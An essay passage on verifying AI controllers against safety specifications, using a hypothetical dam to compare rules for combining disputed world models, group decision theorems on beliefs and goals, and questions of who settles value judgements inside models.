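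This is weak support for the method as a practical tool, and Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives guardrails a large role. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The Scientist AI would estimate the harm from each action another AI system proposed, and block the action if the risk was above what people had agreed to tolerate.

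### Vetoes, membership and empty guarantees

Under the worst-case rule, the most pessimistic model alone determines the result. The developers of A and B could halve or double their estimates, and the controller would still fail because of C. A rival company could block the controller with a single alarming model that survived screening. Roussos and colleagues warn that if the set of models is too large, insurers would have to turn down much of the hurricane business they now accept.

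Careful screening is part of the answer, since a model without good evidence shouldn't be in the set. An operator can also often satisfy the pessimist by giving something up, as by lowering the water. This second answer is much weaker for systems whose risk nobody knows how to reduce.

The rule also shifts the dispute from how much weight each model deserves to which models are credible. People find it easier to say whether C is credible than whether it deserves 5% or 13% of the weight, but more depends on their answer. In a linear pool, the controller passes whether C has 3% of the weight or none. Under the worst-case rule, the controller fails if C is even barely credible and passes if C is excluded, so both sides will fight hardest over models of borderline credibility.

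A formula could decide which models count as credible. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, keep every candidate whose *relative likelihood*, the probability it gives to the data divided by the probability the best-fitting candidate gives, is at least some cut-off. A cut-off of 1 keeps only the best fit, and lowering it towards 0 lets in everything. They report that their method avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance, a better trade-off than the infra-Bayesian program achieved in safe worlds.

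They had plenty of relevant data, but there is very little for the dam. After sixty years without an overflow, B's relative likelihood is 0.96 and C's is 0.75. An invented model that predicted an overflow every hundred years would score 0.55, so it would pass a cut-off of one half even if its hydrology were bad. People would still have to screen the models on their merits.

If the set of models is too wide, the guarantee may be empty. For example, no controller could pass if a flood model allowed any amount of rain. This is a serious problem for anything that involves human behaviour, where it's hard to rule much out. The failure is at least obvious, since a verifier that can only show the risk is below 100% will mislead nobody. A developer could make the result more useful by reporting how wide the set can get before the system fails.

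### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

In *robust decision making*, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, analysts start with a plan and look for its weaknesses. They test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then use a statistical search to find a short description of the cases in which it misses its targets. The people responsible for the plan discuss whether those cases are plausible, change the plan and test it again.

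RAND researchers did this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. Its long-term plan did badly if the region became much drier, climate change reduced water imports more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could concentrate on that combination without agreeing on a probability for every possible future.

For the dam, the search would point to stalled storms. The table varies how often storms stall, holds fixed model C's 25% chance that a stalled storm causes an overflow, and leaves out ordinary floods.

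| A storm stalls once in | Yearly risk, full level | Yearly risk, lower level |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| 50 years (model C) | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| 100 years | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |
| 250 years | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 500 years | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

At the full water level, the controller fails if storms stall more often than once in 250 years. At the lower level, it fails only if they stall more often than about once in 42 years. The town can now ask meteorologists how often storms stall over valleys like this one, instead of having to ask which hydrologist is right. The meteorologists can look for evidence in the records of many valleys.

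Because proofs take little effort to produce, the developer of an AI system could run such a search over thousands of variants of a world model. But the regulator still has to judge the results. If the meteorologists answer "somewhere between once in 100 years and once in 400", for example, the regulator has to decide whether to allow the full water level.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

The *confidence approach* lets the size of the set of models depend on how much is at stake. The philosopher Brian Hill developed it, and Roussos and colleagues adapted it to collections of models. The decision-maker arranges the models in sets, each containing the one before. A larger set deserves more confidence, since it rules out less. The decision-maker then judges the stakes, decides how much confidence they require, and applies a rule such as maximin to the smallest set that provides it.

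They illustrate it with an insurer that sells one policy, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The premium has to cover the expected payout plus $5,000 for the capital the insurer must hold. Ten invented models give probabilities of a strike between 0.0061 and 0.0092. Their weighted average is 0.0072, which makes the premium $5,720.

In the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best-scoring model and adds the others in order of score. Sets of up to four models provide low confidence, five to eight provide medium confidence, and nine or ten provide high confidence. The insurer first planned to start the high level at eight models, but moved it to nine because the eighth model came from another region and the modellers didn't want a decision to depend on it.

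The insurer considers its stakes moderately high and requires medium confidence. The five best models give estimates from 0.0068 to 0.0076, so maximin uses 0.0076 and the premium is $5,760. At high confidence, it would use 0.0091, for a premium of $5,910. Real insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they sometimes multiply the average by a safety factor instead. Doubling the average would give a premium of $6,440, but there is no reason to choose two over any other number.

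At the dam, the town might start with model B and add the others.

| Confidence required | Set | Highest yearly risk, full level | Highest yearly risk, lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | {B} | 0.0008 | 0.00013 |
| Medium | {A, B} | 0.0008 | 0.00013 |
| High | {A, B, C} | 0.005 | 0.00083 |

A short trial with engineers standing at the gates might need only low or medium confidence, so the controller could run with the water at its full level. Unattended control above a town surely needs high confidence, and the controller passes that standard only if the water is kept lower. Adding A to the set doesn't change the maximin result, because A is more optimistic than B.

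Starting with B matters, because if the town had started with C, the controller would fail at the full level whatever the stakes. Roussos and colleagues advise starting with the best model if the evidence identifies one. If the others can't be reliably ranked, they advise adding them in order of how close their results are to the first model's. That gives the order in the table, since B's risk is much closer to A's than to C's.

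But the town's records don't show which model is best for rare storms. If the town can't defend any starting point, including a statistical one such as an average, Roussos and colleagues recommend using the full range of the models' results. For the dam, that means returning to the worst-case rule, under which the controller fails at the full level even in a trial.

The approach also depends on an honest judgement of the stakes. An insurer mostly risks its own money, whereas a dam operator risks other people's homes. Roussos and colleagues suggest that public and political debate could set the level of confidence required for public decisions. The town should settle that level, like the constants in the climate weighting formula, before anyone runs the verifier.

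## When the parties disagree about facts and goals at once

So far everyone at the dam has wanted an overflow risk below 0.001 a year and has disagreed only about the river. Real parties often have different goals as well. The power company cares mainly about revenue, the town cares about floods and drinking water, and the two may also expect different weather.

Averaging the parties' beliefs and goals separately, then choosing the option that does best on those averages, can mean rejecting a plan that every party wants. Suppose a developer offers a new controller that releases water earlier in the autumn. In a wet year, it spares the town some flooding but forces the company to sell power cheaply. In a dry year, the company sells power at high prices but the town runs short of drinking water. Compared with the present arrangement, the town gains £1 million in a wet year and loses £2 million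 in a dry one, while the company loses £2 million in a wet year and gains £1 million in a dry one.

The town thinks a wet year is 80% likely, so it expects to gain 0.8 × £1m − 0.2 × £2m = £400,000. The company thinks a wet year is only 20% likely and expects to gain the same amount, so both approve. The table shows what each would expect to gain, in millions of pounds, if they shared a probability.

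| Shared probability of a wet year | Town | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the town's) | +0.4 | −1.4 | −1 |
| 50% (the average) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 20% (the company's) | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1 |

Whatever the weather, one side gains £1 million and the other loses £2 million, so the total is always a loss of £1 million. A group that averages its members' beliefs and goals will therefore reject the controller, even though both members want it.

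### Two impossibility theorems

According to the *Pareto principle*, if every member of a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied groups that follow this principle and maximize expected utility, where *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only on its members' values, and that the group adopts any belief all its members share. They proved that under these conditions the group's beliefs must be those of one member, whom economists call a dictator.

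The example of the town and the company shows roughly why. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that when everyone agrees on the probabilities, a group that respects the Pareto principle must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose the group gives the town's interests a weight of 0.9 and the company's 0.1, and a new controller keeps the town's stakes the same but multiplies the company's by nine, so that the company loses 18 in a wet year and gains 9 in a dry one. The company still approves, because the larger stakes don't change the sign of its expected gain. But the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 18 = −0.9 in a wet year, and also −0.9 in a dry one, so the group rejects the controller whatever it believes about the weather.

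The same construction works for other weights if we multiply the company's original stakes by the ratio of the town's weight to the company's. It fails only if one party has all the weight. Even then, a group that counted only the town's interests but put the chance of a wet year at 60% would reject the original controller, even though both parties want it. To avoid such cases, the group has to take its goals and beliefs from the same party.

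In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), the French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved a related result about groups that follow every unanimous strict preference of their members. Such a group must copy one member's beliefs or one member's goals if three conditions hold. First, the members and the group all follow Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, so each maximizes expected utility using a single set of probabilities. Second, everyone can divide any possible event into less probable ones. Third, the members' beliefs or goals differ enough that nobody's are a weighted combination of the others'.

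A stronger version of the Pareto principle also requires the group to prefer an option when one member prefers it and the rest are indifferent. A dictatorship fails this requirement because the group is indifferent whenever the dictator is, even if another member has a preference. Mongin showed that no other rule meets it either. An earlier version of the paper, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), allows for exceptions when the members have identical beliefs or identical goals. Exceptions can also arise when one member's beliefs or goals are a combination of the others'.

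Guaranteed safe AI separates facts from goals, as Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed. Experts settle the world model, and public deliberation is supposed to settle the specification. Even if both steps go perfectly, the verifier may reject an AI system that every party wants. The theorems show that no better averaging formula will prevent this. It therefore matters whether the rejected systems were worth having.

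### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. For example, a town and a company might both want the same controller, the town because it expects rain and the company because it expects drought. Mongin wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced other economists long before a journal published it.

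Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country dislike the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The rest love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin concludes that an international organisation shouldn't use their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

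He argues that a decision-maker acting for a group needs a reason to prefer one option, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. The reasons have to come from the members. When the members favor the same option for conflicting reasons, their agreement doesn't give the decision-maker a reason to choose it. The bridge might still be a good idea, because the decision-maker might find that one side's reasons are good.

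Even a slight disagreement about probability can lead parties with opposite goals to favor the same plan. Suppose the town thinks a wet year is 60% likely and the company thinks it is 55% likely. Add a spinner that both agree has an 87% chance of landing on red. The town gives "wet and red" a probability of about 52%, while the company gives it about 48%. If they want opposite outcomes, a plan that gives the town its preferred outcome on "wet and red" and the company its preferred outcome otherwise can appeal to both, because each thinks its own outcome is more likely. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms there are infinitely many such plans whenever beliefs differ and the parties rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

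The best argument for counting the agreement at the dam in the controller's favour is that both parties are adults who understand the deal. But because the stakes are money, they could get what they like about the controller without installing it. The company could promise the town £1.5 million if the year is wet, and the town could promise the company the same amount if it is dry. Each would then expect to gain £900,000. Wet or dry, each would also end up £500,000 better off than with the controller, which is equivalent to making the same bet and throwing away £1 million.

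The agreement is therefore poor evidence that the controller does any good, though it may still matter as consent. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. A town and a company that insist on the controller may have the right to risk their own money on it, but they have no right to risk the homes of people downstream, so their agreement can't replace the limit on overflows.

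In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a simple test of whether everyone would gain under some single probability. The town gains only if a wet year is more than two thirds likely, and the company only if it is less than one third likely. No probability satisfies both, so the controller fails the test. A regulator could run the test on any deployment where the parties will state their gains and losses separately from their forecasts.

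Mongin extends his objection to cases without any uncertainty. In one such case, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" support it for the first effect and "sentimentalists" for the second, and each group puts up with the effect it dislikes. He thinks their agreement is spurious too, but this claim is much less convincing. Both groups know exactly what they will get, so their agreement looks like an ordinary compromise.

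### Counting agreement only where beliefs are shared

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and staying at home at 0, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both can want the duel only if at least one of them badly overestimates his chances.

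Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken the Pareto principle so that it applies only to lotteries, their term for options where everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

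Surprisingly, a condition that applies only to shared beliefs determines how the group combines beliefs that differ. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it, so the group must be too, which means the group also gives it a probability of 50%. From this, Gilboa and colleagues show that the group's probability for any event must be a linear function of the members' probabilities for that event alone.

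So a group can average both beliefs and goals if it is willing to overrule spurious agreement, which seems justified. With equal weights, the group would give a wet year a 50% probability and reject the controller. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and without further conditions one person could get all the weight. The weakened principle also covers less when probabilities are hard to agree on. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of wars or financial crises in 2060, which may not have objective probabilities.

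Mongin's further objection applies even when people agree on both the facts and the goals. Suppose an urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. A regulator asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, the chance that the other person also drew white, while someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%, the chance that the other person also drew black.

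If both answer 10%, their average is 10%. But the regulator can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging fails because each person has evidence that the other lacks. If they had told each other their answers, both would have changed their minds. At the dam, the company may have turbine records that the town has never seen. The company and the town should exchange evidence before anyone counts their agreement or averages their forecasts.

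Another approach, which Mongin calls the *ex post* school, uses the members' goals but lets the decision-maker form probabilities from all available information. He complains that its supporters don't say how. For an AI guarantee, the earthquake procedure and the other methods for choosing and combining models are attempts to fill that gap. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, recommends averaging goals linearly and beliefs geometrically, so that the group also updates consistently as evidence arrives. This makes no difference for the controller, because the geometric pool of 80% and 20% is also 50%. It would bring back the geometric pool's sensitivity to very low estimates for rare floods.

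Parties may also be unsure of their own probabilities. In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon let each person hold a set of probabilities, and count a preference only if it holds under every probability in their set. Suppose the town puts the chance of a wet year anywhere from 50% to 90%, and the company anywhere from 10% to 50%. At 50% the town would be worse off with the controller, so the town no longer clearly prefers having it. The company doesn't either, so the spurious agreement disappears.

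If both parties clearly preferred some other plan, both would gain from it at 50%, the one probability their ranges share. A group that used 50% would then also approve the plan, whatever weights it gave to their interests. But if the town's range were 75% to 85% and the company's 15% to 25%, both would clearly prefer the new controller and the problem would return. Using ranges therefore helps when the parties are unsure enough for their ranges to overlap, but does little when they confidently disagree.

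### A controller that settles bets

Andrew Critch instead keeps the Pareto principle in full and gives up the idea that the group needs one set of beliefs. He wants to make it easier for parties such as two nations to agree to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks which policies are *Pareto optimal* when each party judges by its own beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if, by those beliefs, no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another.

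Write *o* for everything the AI system has observed so far. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that at every step it maximizes

*w*₁P₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ | *o*].

Here P₁(*o*) is the probability that party 1 assigned to those observations, given the system's actions, and E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] is the utility that party 1 now expects. The system uses each party's own beliefs to estimate what is good for that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability the party assigned to what happened, so a party that predicts well gains influence over later decisions.

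Critch's proof uses an imaginary coin toss whose hidden result determines which party is right about the world, and therefore which party the system should serve. The system would use Bayes' rule to estimate how the coin landed. Nobody has to believe the coin is real, but a Pareto optimal policy must act as if it were. Critch admits that this mixes up "is" and "ought", because it treats evidence that a party is right about the facts as evidence that its goals are the right ones.

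His example is a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red, and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake gives them only 20 each. A robot with fixed weights can't match this, and if the weights are roughly equal, it always splits the cake.

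Suppose the dam's controller follows such a policy for several years. The town and the company start with equal influence, and each treats the years as independent. After one wet year, the ratio of the town's weight to the company's is 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 to 1.

| Wet years in a row | Town's influence | Company's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
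| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

After two wet years, the controller gives the town's interests 16 times the weight of the company's. A dry year would reverse the effect of one wet year.

Both parties could sensibly agree to this in advance. The town expects its influence after the first year to average 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and the company expects 68% for itself by the same calculation. The policy appeals to both because each expects to win the bet, but the two figures add up to 136%, so this is spurious unanimity again.

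After two wet years, the company knows it has lost. It might blame bad luck, since its own forecast gave two wet years in a row a 4% chance. Or it might concede that the town understands the weather better, and let the controller use the town's forecasts from now on. Neither reaction gives it a reason to think its losses matter less than before. Its only reason to accept its 6% is that it signed the agreement, which its customers and future owners may not have signed.

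Critch himself lists several problems. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either party does better than it would by walking away. Parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs or goals. He also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has decided to keep its own, which is unrealistic if one of them has evidence that the other hasn't seen. In 2018 Critch, Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell developed the theory further and tested a simple agent of this kind in a simple environment, but left most of these problems open.

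Most of what the dam's controller observes has little to do with disasters. As with Bayesian model averaging, a tiny but steady advantage in forecasting everyday flows would eventually give one party nearly all the weight. If that party were the company, it would also control how the dam is run in the storm that the town was worried about. The parties might reasonably let the accuracy of their forecasts decide how they share revenue, but they should not let it change the limit on overflows.

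### ARIA's project on safety preferences

In October 2024, the *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Ammann now directs, offered £3.4 million for social and political research, including ways to handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals, risk tolerances and preferences. This list did not include differences in beliefs. The programme now funds six teams, and Markus Brill, a specialist in voting theory, leads the one that studies how to aggregate safety preferences.

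*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026), one of the project's first results, gives rules for deciding which options a society should consent to. The rules may accept all of the options or none, rather than picking one winner. Each voter says how good each option is and which options are acceptable. An option can fail because too few voters accept it, because it imposes too much on a minority, or because a clearly better one is available.

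To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if everyone in the group finds it unacceptable and prefers more than a fraction 1 − *s* of the options to it. Suppose 100 residents vote on ten ways of running the dam, and 25 of them live on the flood plain. Those 25 can block a plan if they all find it unacceptable and all rank at least eight other plans above it. If they rank the plans alike and find the lowest two unacceptable, they can block both, whatever the other 75 want.

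The rule protects a minority whose views averaging would override, and it identifies who blocked each plan. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a plan becomes harder to block as more voters accept it. They tested their rules on five datasets, from political elections to ethical judgements about AI. Rules that could break one of the three principles in theory also broke it in those datasets.

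But voters report only how much they like each option, not what they believe about it. If the town and the company voted on the new controller, both would accept it, so it would pass any threshold of support. Nobody could block it, because only voters who find an option unacceptable can help to do that. Under the rules, the town and the company would have consented to a controller that loses them a combined £1 million a year.

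The rules would work better if people voted on outcomes instead of controllers. Residents could say whether they would accept an overflow once in a thousand years, or a water shortage once in ten, without forecasting the weather. Their answers would go into the specification, and the forecasts would stay in the world model. The verifier would then sometimes reject a controller that everyone wanted, as the theorems imply. The developer would have to show that the parties wanted it for compatible reasons.

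## Value judgements inside models, and who may settle them

Residents can put an outcome into the specification only if the world model represents it. Suppose about 300 people live in an informal settlement on low ground between the dam and the town. They have no title to the land, so the land registry doesn't list their homes. The developers of flood model C took their map of homes from the registry, so the model omits these homes.

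Like an overflow, a large release through the gates can flood the settlement, even if it doesn't reach the town. The controller has to open the gates more often to keep the reservoir low. Suppose the yearly probability of a release that floods only the settlement is 0.004 at the full water level and 0.02 at the lower one. The table shows the probability under model C that at least one home on the map floods in a year, assuming overflows and harmful releases never happen in the same year.

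| Homes on the map | Full water level | Lower water level | Safer level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered homes only | 0.005 | 0.0008 | Lower |
| The settlement as well | 0.009 | 0.021 | Full |

On the registry's map, which omits the settlement, lowering the water brings the risk under the limit of 0.001, and the verifier can prove it. When the settlement is added, the controller fails at both water levels, and lowering the water more than doubles the risk, although the hydrology is unchanged. If the settlement is also missing during training, a controller trained to protect registered homes will learn to send water through the settlement, because the model doesn't penalize floods there.

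Developers make a similar choice when they decide which errors to guard against. They may design a flood-warning model to overestimate floods so that it misses very few, but design a power-generation model to avoid false alarms because each one wastes water. They also choose where to tune the model, adjusting uncertain settings until its results match observations there. A setting that improves the match at the town's gauge can worsen it at the settlement.

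### The argument from inductive risk

According to the *value-free ideal*, moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study, but not their judgement of what the evidence supports. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists can't do their job without making value judgements. Henschen sets out the reasoning in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and they accept one only if they decide that its probability is high enough. Deciding what is high enough takes a value judgement.

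*Inductive risk* is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. If *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is true, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*₁, where *L*₁ is the cost of accepting it wrongly. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *pL*₂, where *L*₂ is the cost of rejecting it wrongly. Accepting is better when

*p* > *L*₁/(*L*₁ + *L*₂).

Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If wrongly passing the buckles is about as bad as wrongly rejecting them, a probability just over 50% is enough to accept the claim. If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability has to exceed 99.9%.

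Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to steps that come long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined liver slides from the same experiment counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, while leaving it out risks missing a danger to health. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* uses this against the idea that scientists can settle the evidence first and bring in values only to break ties, since they do some of the weighing while describing the evidence.

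The dam's hydrologists might face a similar choice. Suppose model C's estimate that a storm stalls once in 50 years is based on two storms in a century, one known only from a 1911 high-water mark on a church wall. Some hydrologists think melting snow caused the 1911 flood. If they leave it out, the estimate becomes one stalled storm in 100 years, and the estimated overflow risk at the full level falls from 0.005 to 0.0025.

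### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to monkeys, and a mistake would be much worse for the children. No single standard of proof suits both uses, and the scientist can't foresee every use. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let each user judge how bad a mistake would be.

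This works well for the mark on the church wall, because nobody has to decide which mistake would be worse. A hydrologist who thinks there is a 60% chance that a stalled storm caused the mark can report a risk of 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.004, along with the two figures behind it.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has to accept the hypothesis that 60% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that being 60% confident in something doesn't involve accepting a second hypothesis about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right, but a hydrologist still has to decide when to stop checking and publish a report. That decision depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

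Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg gave a different answer in 2010, drawing on climate models. Modellers have to set priorities, such as whether to work first on global temperature or regional rainfall. Over decades, many people make thousands of these choices, and each one limits the next. Errors in one part of a model can also cancel errors in another, so nobody can reverse one old choice without affecting the rest. The probabilities that scientists calculate with the models depend on all these choices, and even a modeller who reports a probability honestly may be unable to say what it would have been if earlier modellers had set different priorities.

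Wendy Parker thought Winsberg had exaggerated. Modellers often choose an equation because the code already exists or because it runs faster, which are practical reasons rather than moral ones. Scientists can also report broad ranges, which are less sensitive to past choices than exact probabilities. Both points are fair, but a choice made for convenience can still leave some people worse protected than others, and at the dam a broad range often includes the legal limit.

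In 2018 Parker and Winsberg described a more specific problem. Bayesian scientists need to know how probable their data would be under each theory, and they often run a model to find out. The model's estimates are better for the places and quantities its developers worked on most. Suppose old water marks in the settlement are five times as likely if storms sometimes stall over the hills as if they never do. Finding the marks should then multiply the odds that storms stall by five. But a model too coarse to simulate water flowing through the settlement may give the marks the same probability either way, which would leave the odds unchanged.

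The developers had only worked on other parts of the river, and need not have wanted any particular result. Jebeile and Crucifix (2021) use the term *epistemic inequality* for the danger that climate models may serve some regions better than others because of what their makers valued.

### Betz's defence of the value-free ideal

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 on democratic grounds. He argued that if experts build moral judgements into their findings, a few unelected people help to set society's goals without anyone noticing. He accepted that evidence is never complete, but argued that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt whatever one's values. For example, an estimate that the overflow risk is 0.0008 is open to dispute, so a scientist could instead report that models that fit the records give risks from 0.0002 to 0.005, and that the records aren't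 enough to determine which is right. The regulator can then decide how cautious to be.

Deciding when a claim is hedged enough is in principle another value judgement, as critics can object, but it makes no practical difference for a sufficiently cautious claim. Whether A, B and C give the figures in that sentence doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Betz's approach also fits the worst-case rule, which needs only the highest figure in the range and no agreed probabilities.

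Hedging helps much less with the settlement, because nobody doubts that people live there and so there is no uncertainty to report. The range from 0.0002 to 0.005 is correct, but for the wrong quantity, because the model leaves out unregistered homes. The developers should state this omission, but a written caveat wouldn't change the verification, and the controller would still treat the settlement as empty land. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision Making*, treat a model that isn't adequate for informing a public decision as an ethical problem as well as a scientific one, and suggest public participation as one way to manage the values in modelling.

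The value-free ideal is a good rule for judging evidence, and scientists should follow it as far as they can, but they can't use it to decide what the model should represent.

### Who should decide

The case for leaving these choices to qualified experts is mostly practical. A flood model contains thousands of such choices, including how rough to assume the river bed is and how finely to divide the map, and most look trivial to an outsider. Only the modellers know which ones matter. Someone who votes on a setting without understanding it may get the opposite of what they wanted. Professional bodies can also discipline experts who are careless or dishonest. Governments accept a similar arrangement at the IPCC, where they approve the summary line by line but leave the weighting of models to scientists.

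But knowing how water moves doesn't qualify anyone to decide whose homes count, and experts are unlikely to live in the settlement. The earthquake procedure makes an integrator responsible for the result, so it's clear whom to blame, but the people below the dam didn't choose the integrator.

Andrew Schroeder argues that when a scientific choice requires a value judgement, scientists should make it using *democratic values*, meaning those of the public or its representatives, rather than their own. He rejects two alternatives. The first is for scientists to use their own values and disclose them, but a reader who disagrees can't rerun the study with different ones. The second is for each member of the public to rely on scientists who share their values, but then people with different politics would each have their own science.

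A hydrologist at the dam could look for guidance in housing and public safety laws, which may protect anyone who lives below a dam, whether or not they have title to the land. This is practical because the hydrologist doesn't need to convene anybody. But few laws specify which stretch of river to survey, and the majority in the town may not care about the settlement. To deal with prejudice, Schroeder proposes excluding values that are unacceptable in a democracy, but somebody has to decide which values to exclude, and in practice that might be the hydrologist.

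The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that individuals can find their own hidden assumptions. In her account, science becomes objective when people with different outlooks criticise one another's work. She sets four conditions: public venues for criticism, a community that changes its views in response, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and intellectual authority based on the quality of people's arguments rather than their power. A nurse who works in the settlement might ask why the map shows no homes there, a question that three hydrologists using the same registry might never ask.

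Jebeile and Crucifix apply Longino's idea to collections of climate models, proposing to manage values by using a variety of models so that no single group's priorities dominate. For the dam, that might mean adding a fourth model whose developers started from the settlement. That model would add information that another copy of model A would not. But criticism can continue indefinitely, while a regulator has to reach a decision, and Longino's conditions give less guidance on how to conclude the choice than on how to improve it.

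Another answer is to let the affected public deliberate, since they bear the losses and may know things the modellers don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials restricted sheep sales in Cumbria and expected to lift the restrictions within three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the forecast relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, whereas the hill farms had acid, peaty soils in which it stays available to plants. Farmers who knew the hills had little chance to contribute.

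Deliberation takes months, and the people with time to attend may differ from those who stay away. Residents without title to their land may also avoid a meeting that officials attend. A majority can be sincerely wrong about the river. If most residents want cheap power, they have a motive to doubt model C.

Public justification sets a higher standard than majority support. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, argued that a state should justify its basic laws with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and others have extended the idea to ordinary policy. This standard rules out a model in which drowning the people in the settlement carries no penalty, because no one could give them a reason for it that they could reasonably accept. Public justification protects them even if they have no votes, and does so more directly than any of the other proposals.

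It gives much less help in choosing between A and C. Rawls would let officials rely on science in such justifications only when the science isn't controversial, but here it is controversial. A reasonable person can trust either model. At best, people who disagree about the river could all accept a procedure for choosing between the models, or a precaution that satisfies both.

Unanimous acceptance is also easier to obtain than justification. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find a deployment that every stakeholder accepts, or certify that none exists. Each stakeholder has their own measure of a good deployment and their own minimum standard, but says only whether they accept a proposal. Mixtures can help, such as sending 90% of traffic to a powerful but risky system and 10% to a robust one. With the registry's map, the operator could run the reservoir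 at the full level in a random 4% of years and at the lower level in the rest, and the average risk under model C would still be within the limit of 0.001. Everyone in the town might accept this plan, but their agreement would not justify it if they didn't know about the settlement.

These proposals suit different choices. The people affected should have the main say over which harms the model represents, but public justification should limit what a majority may leave out. Experts should judge the evidence, open to criticism from people who don't share their background. When experts must make a value judgement that nobody has time to discuss, Schroeder's rule is a better guide than their own preferences.

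### Residents and modellers in Pickering

Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, flooded several times between 1999 and 2007. Officials had considered building walls through the town, but the cost was too high for the expected benefit under national rules. In an experiment reported in 2011, Stuart Lane, Sarah Whatmore and colleagues brought hydrologists, social scientists and residents together in a group that met for about a year.

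Residents joined the work before the scientists had a finished model. They described the floods they had seen and questioned the assumptions in existing models, and the group became interested in holding water back upstream. The hydrologists then wrote a simple model to test where small earth embankments, called bunds, would reduce the flow through the town. The group presented its findings in Pickering in 2008.

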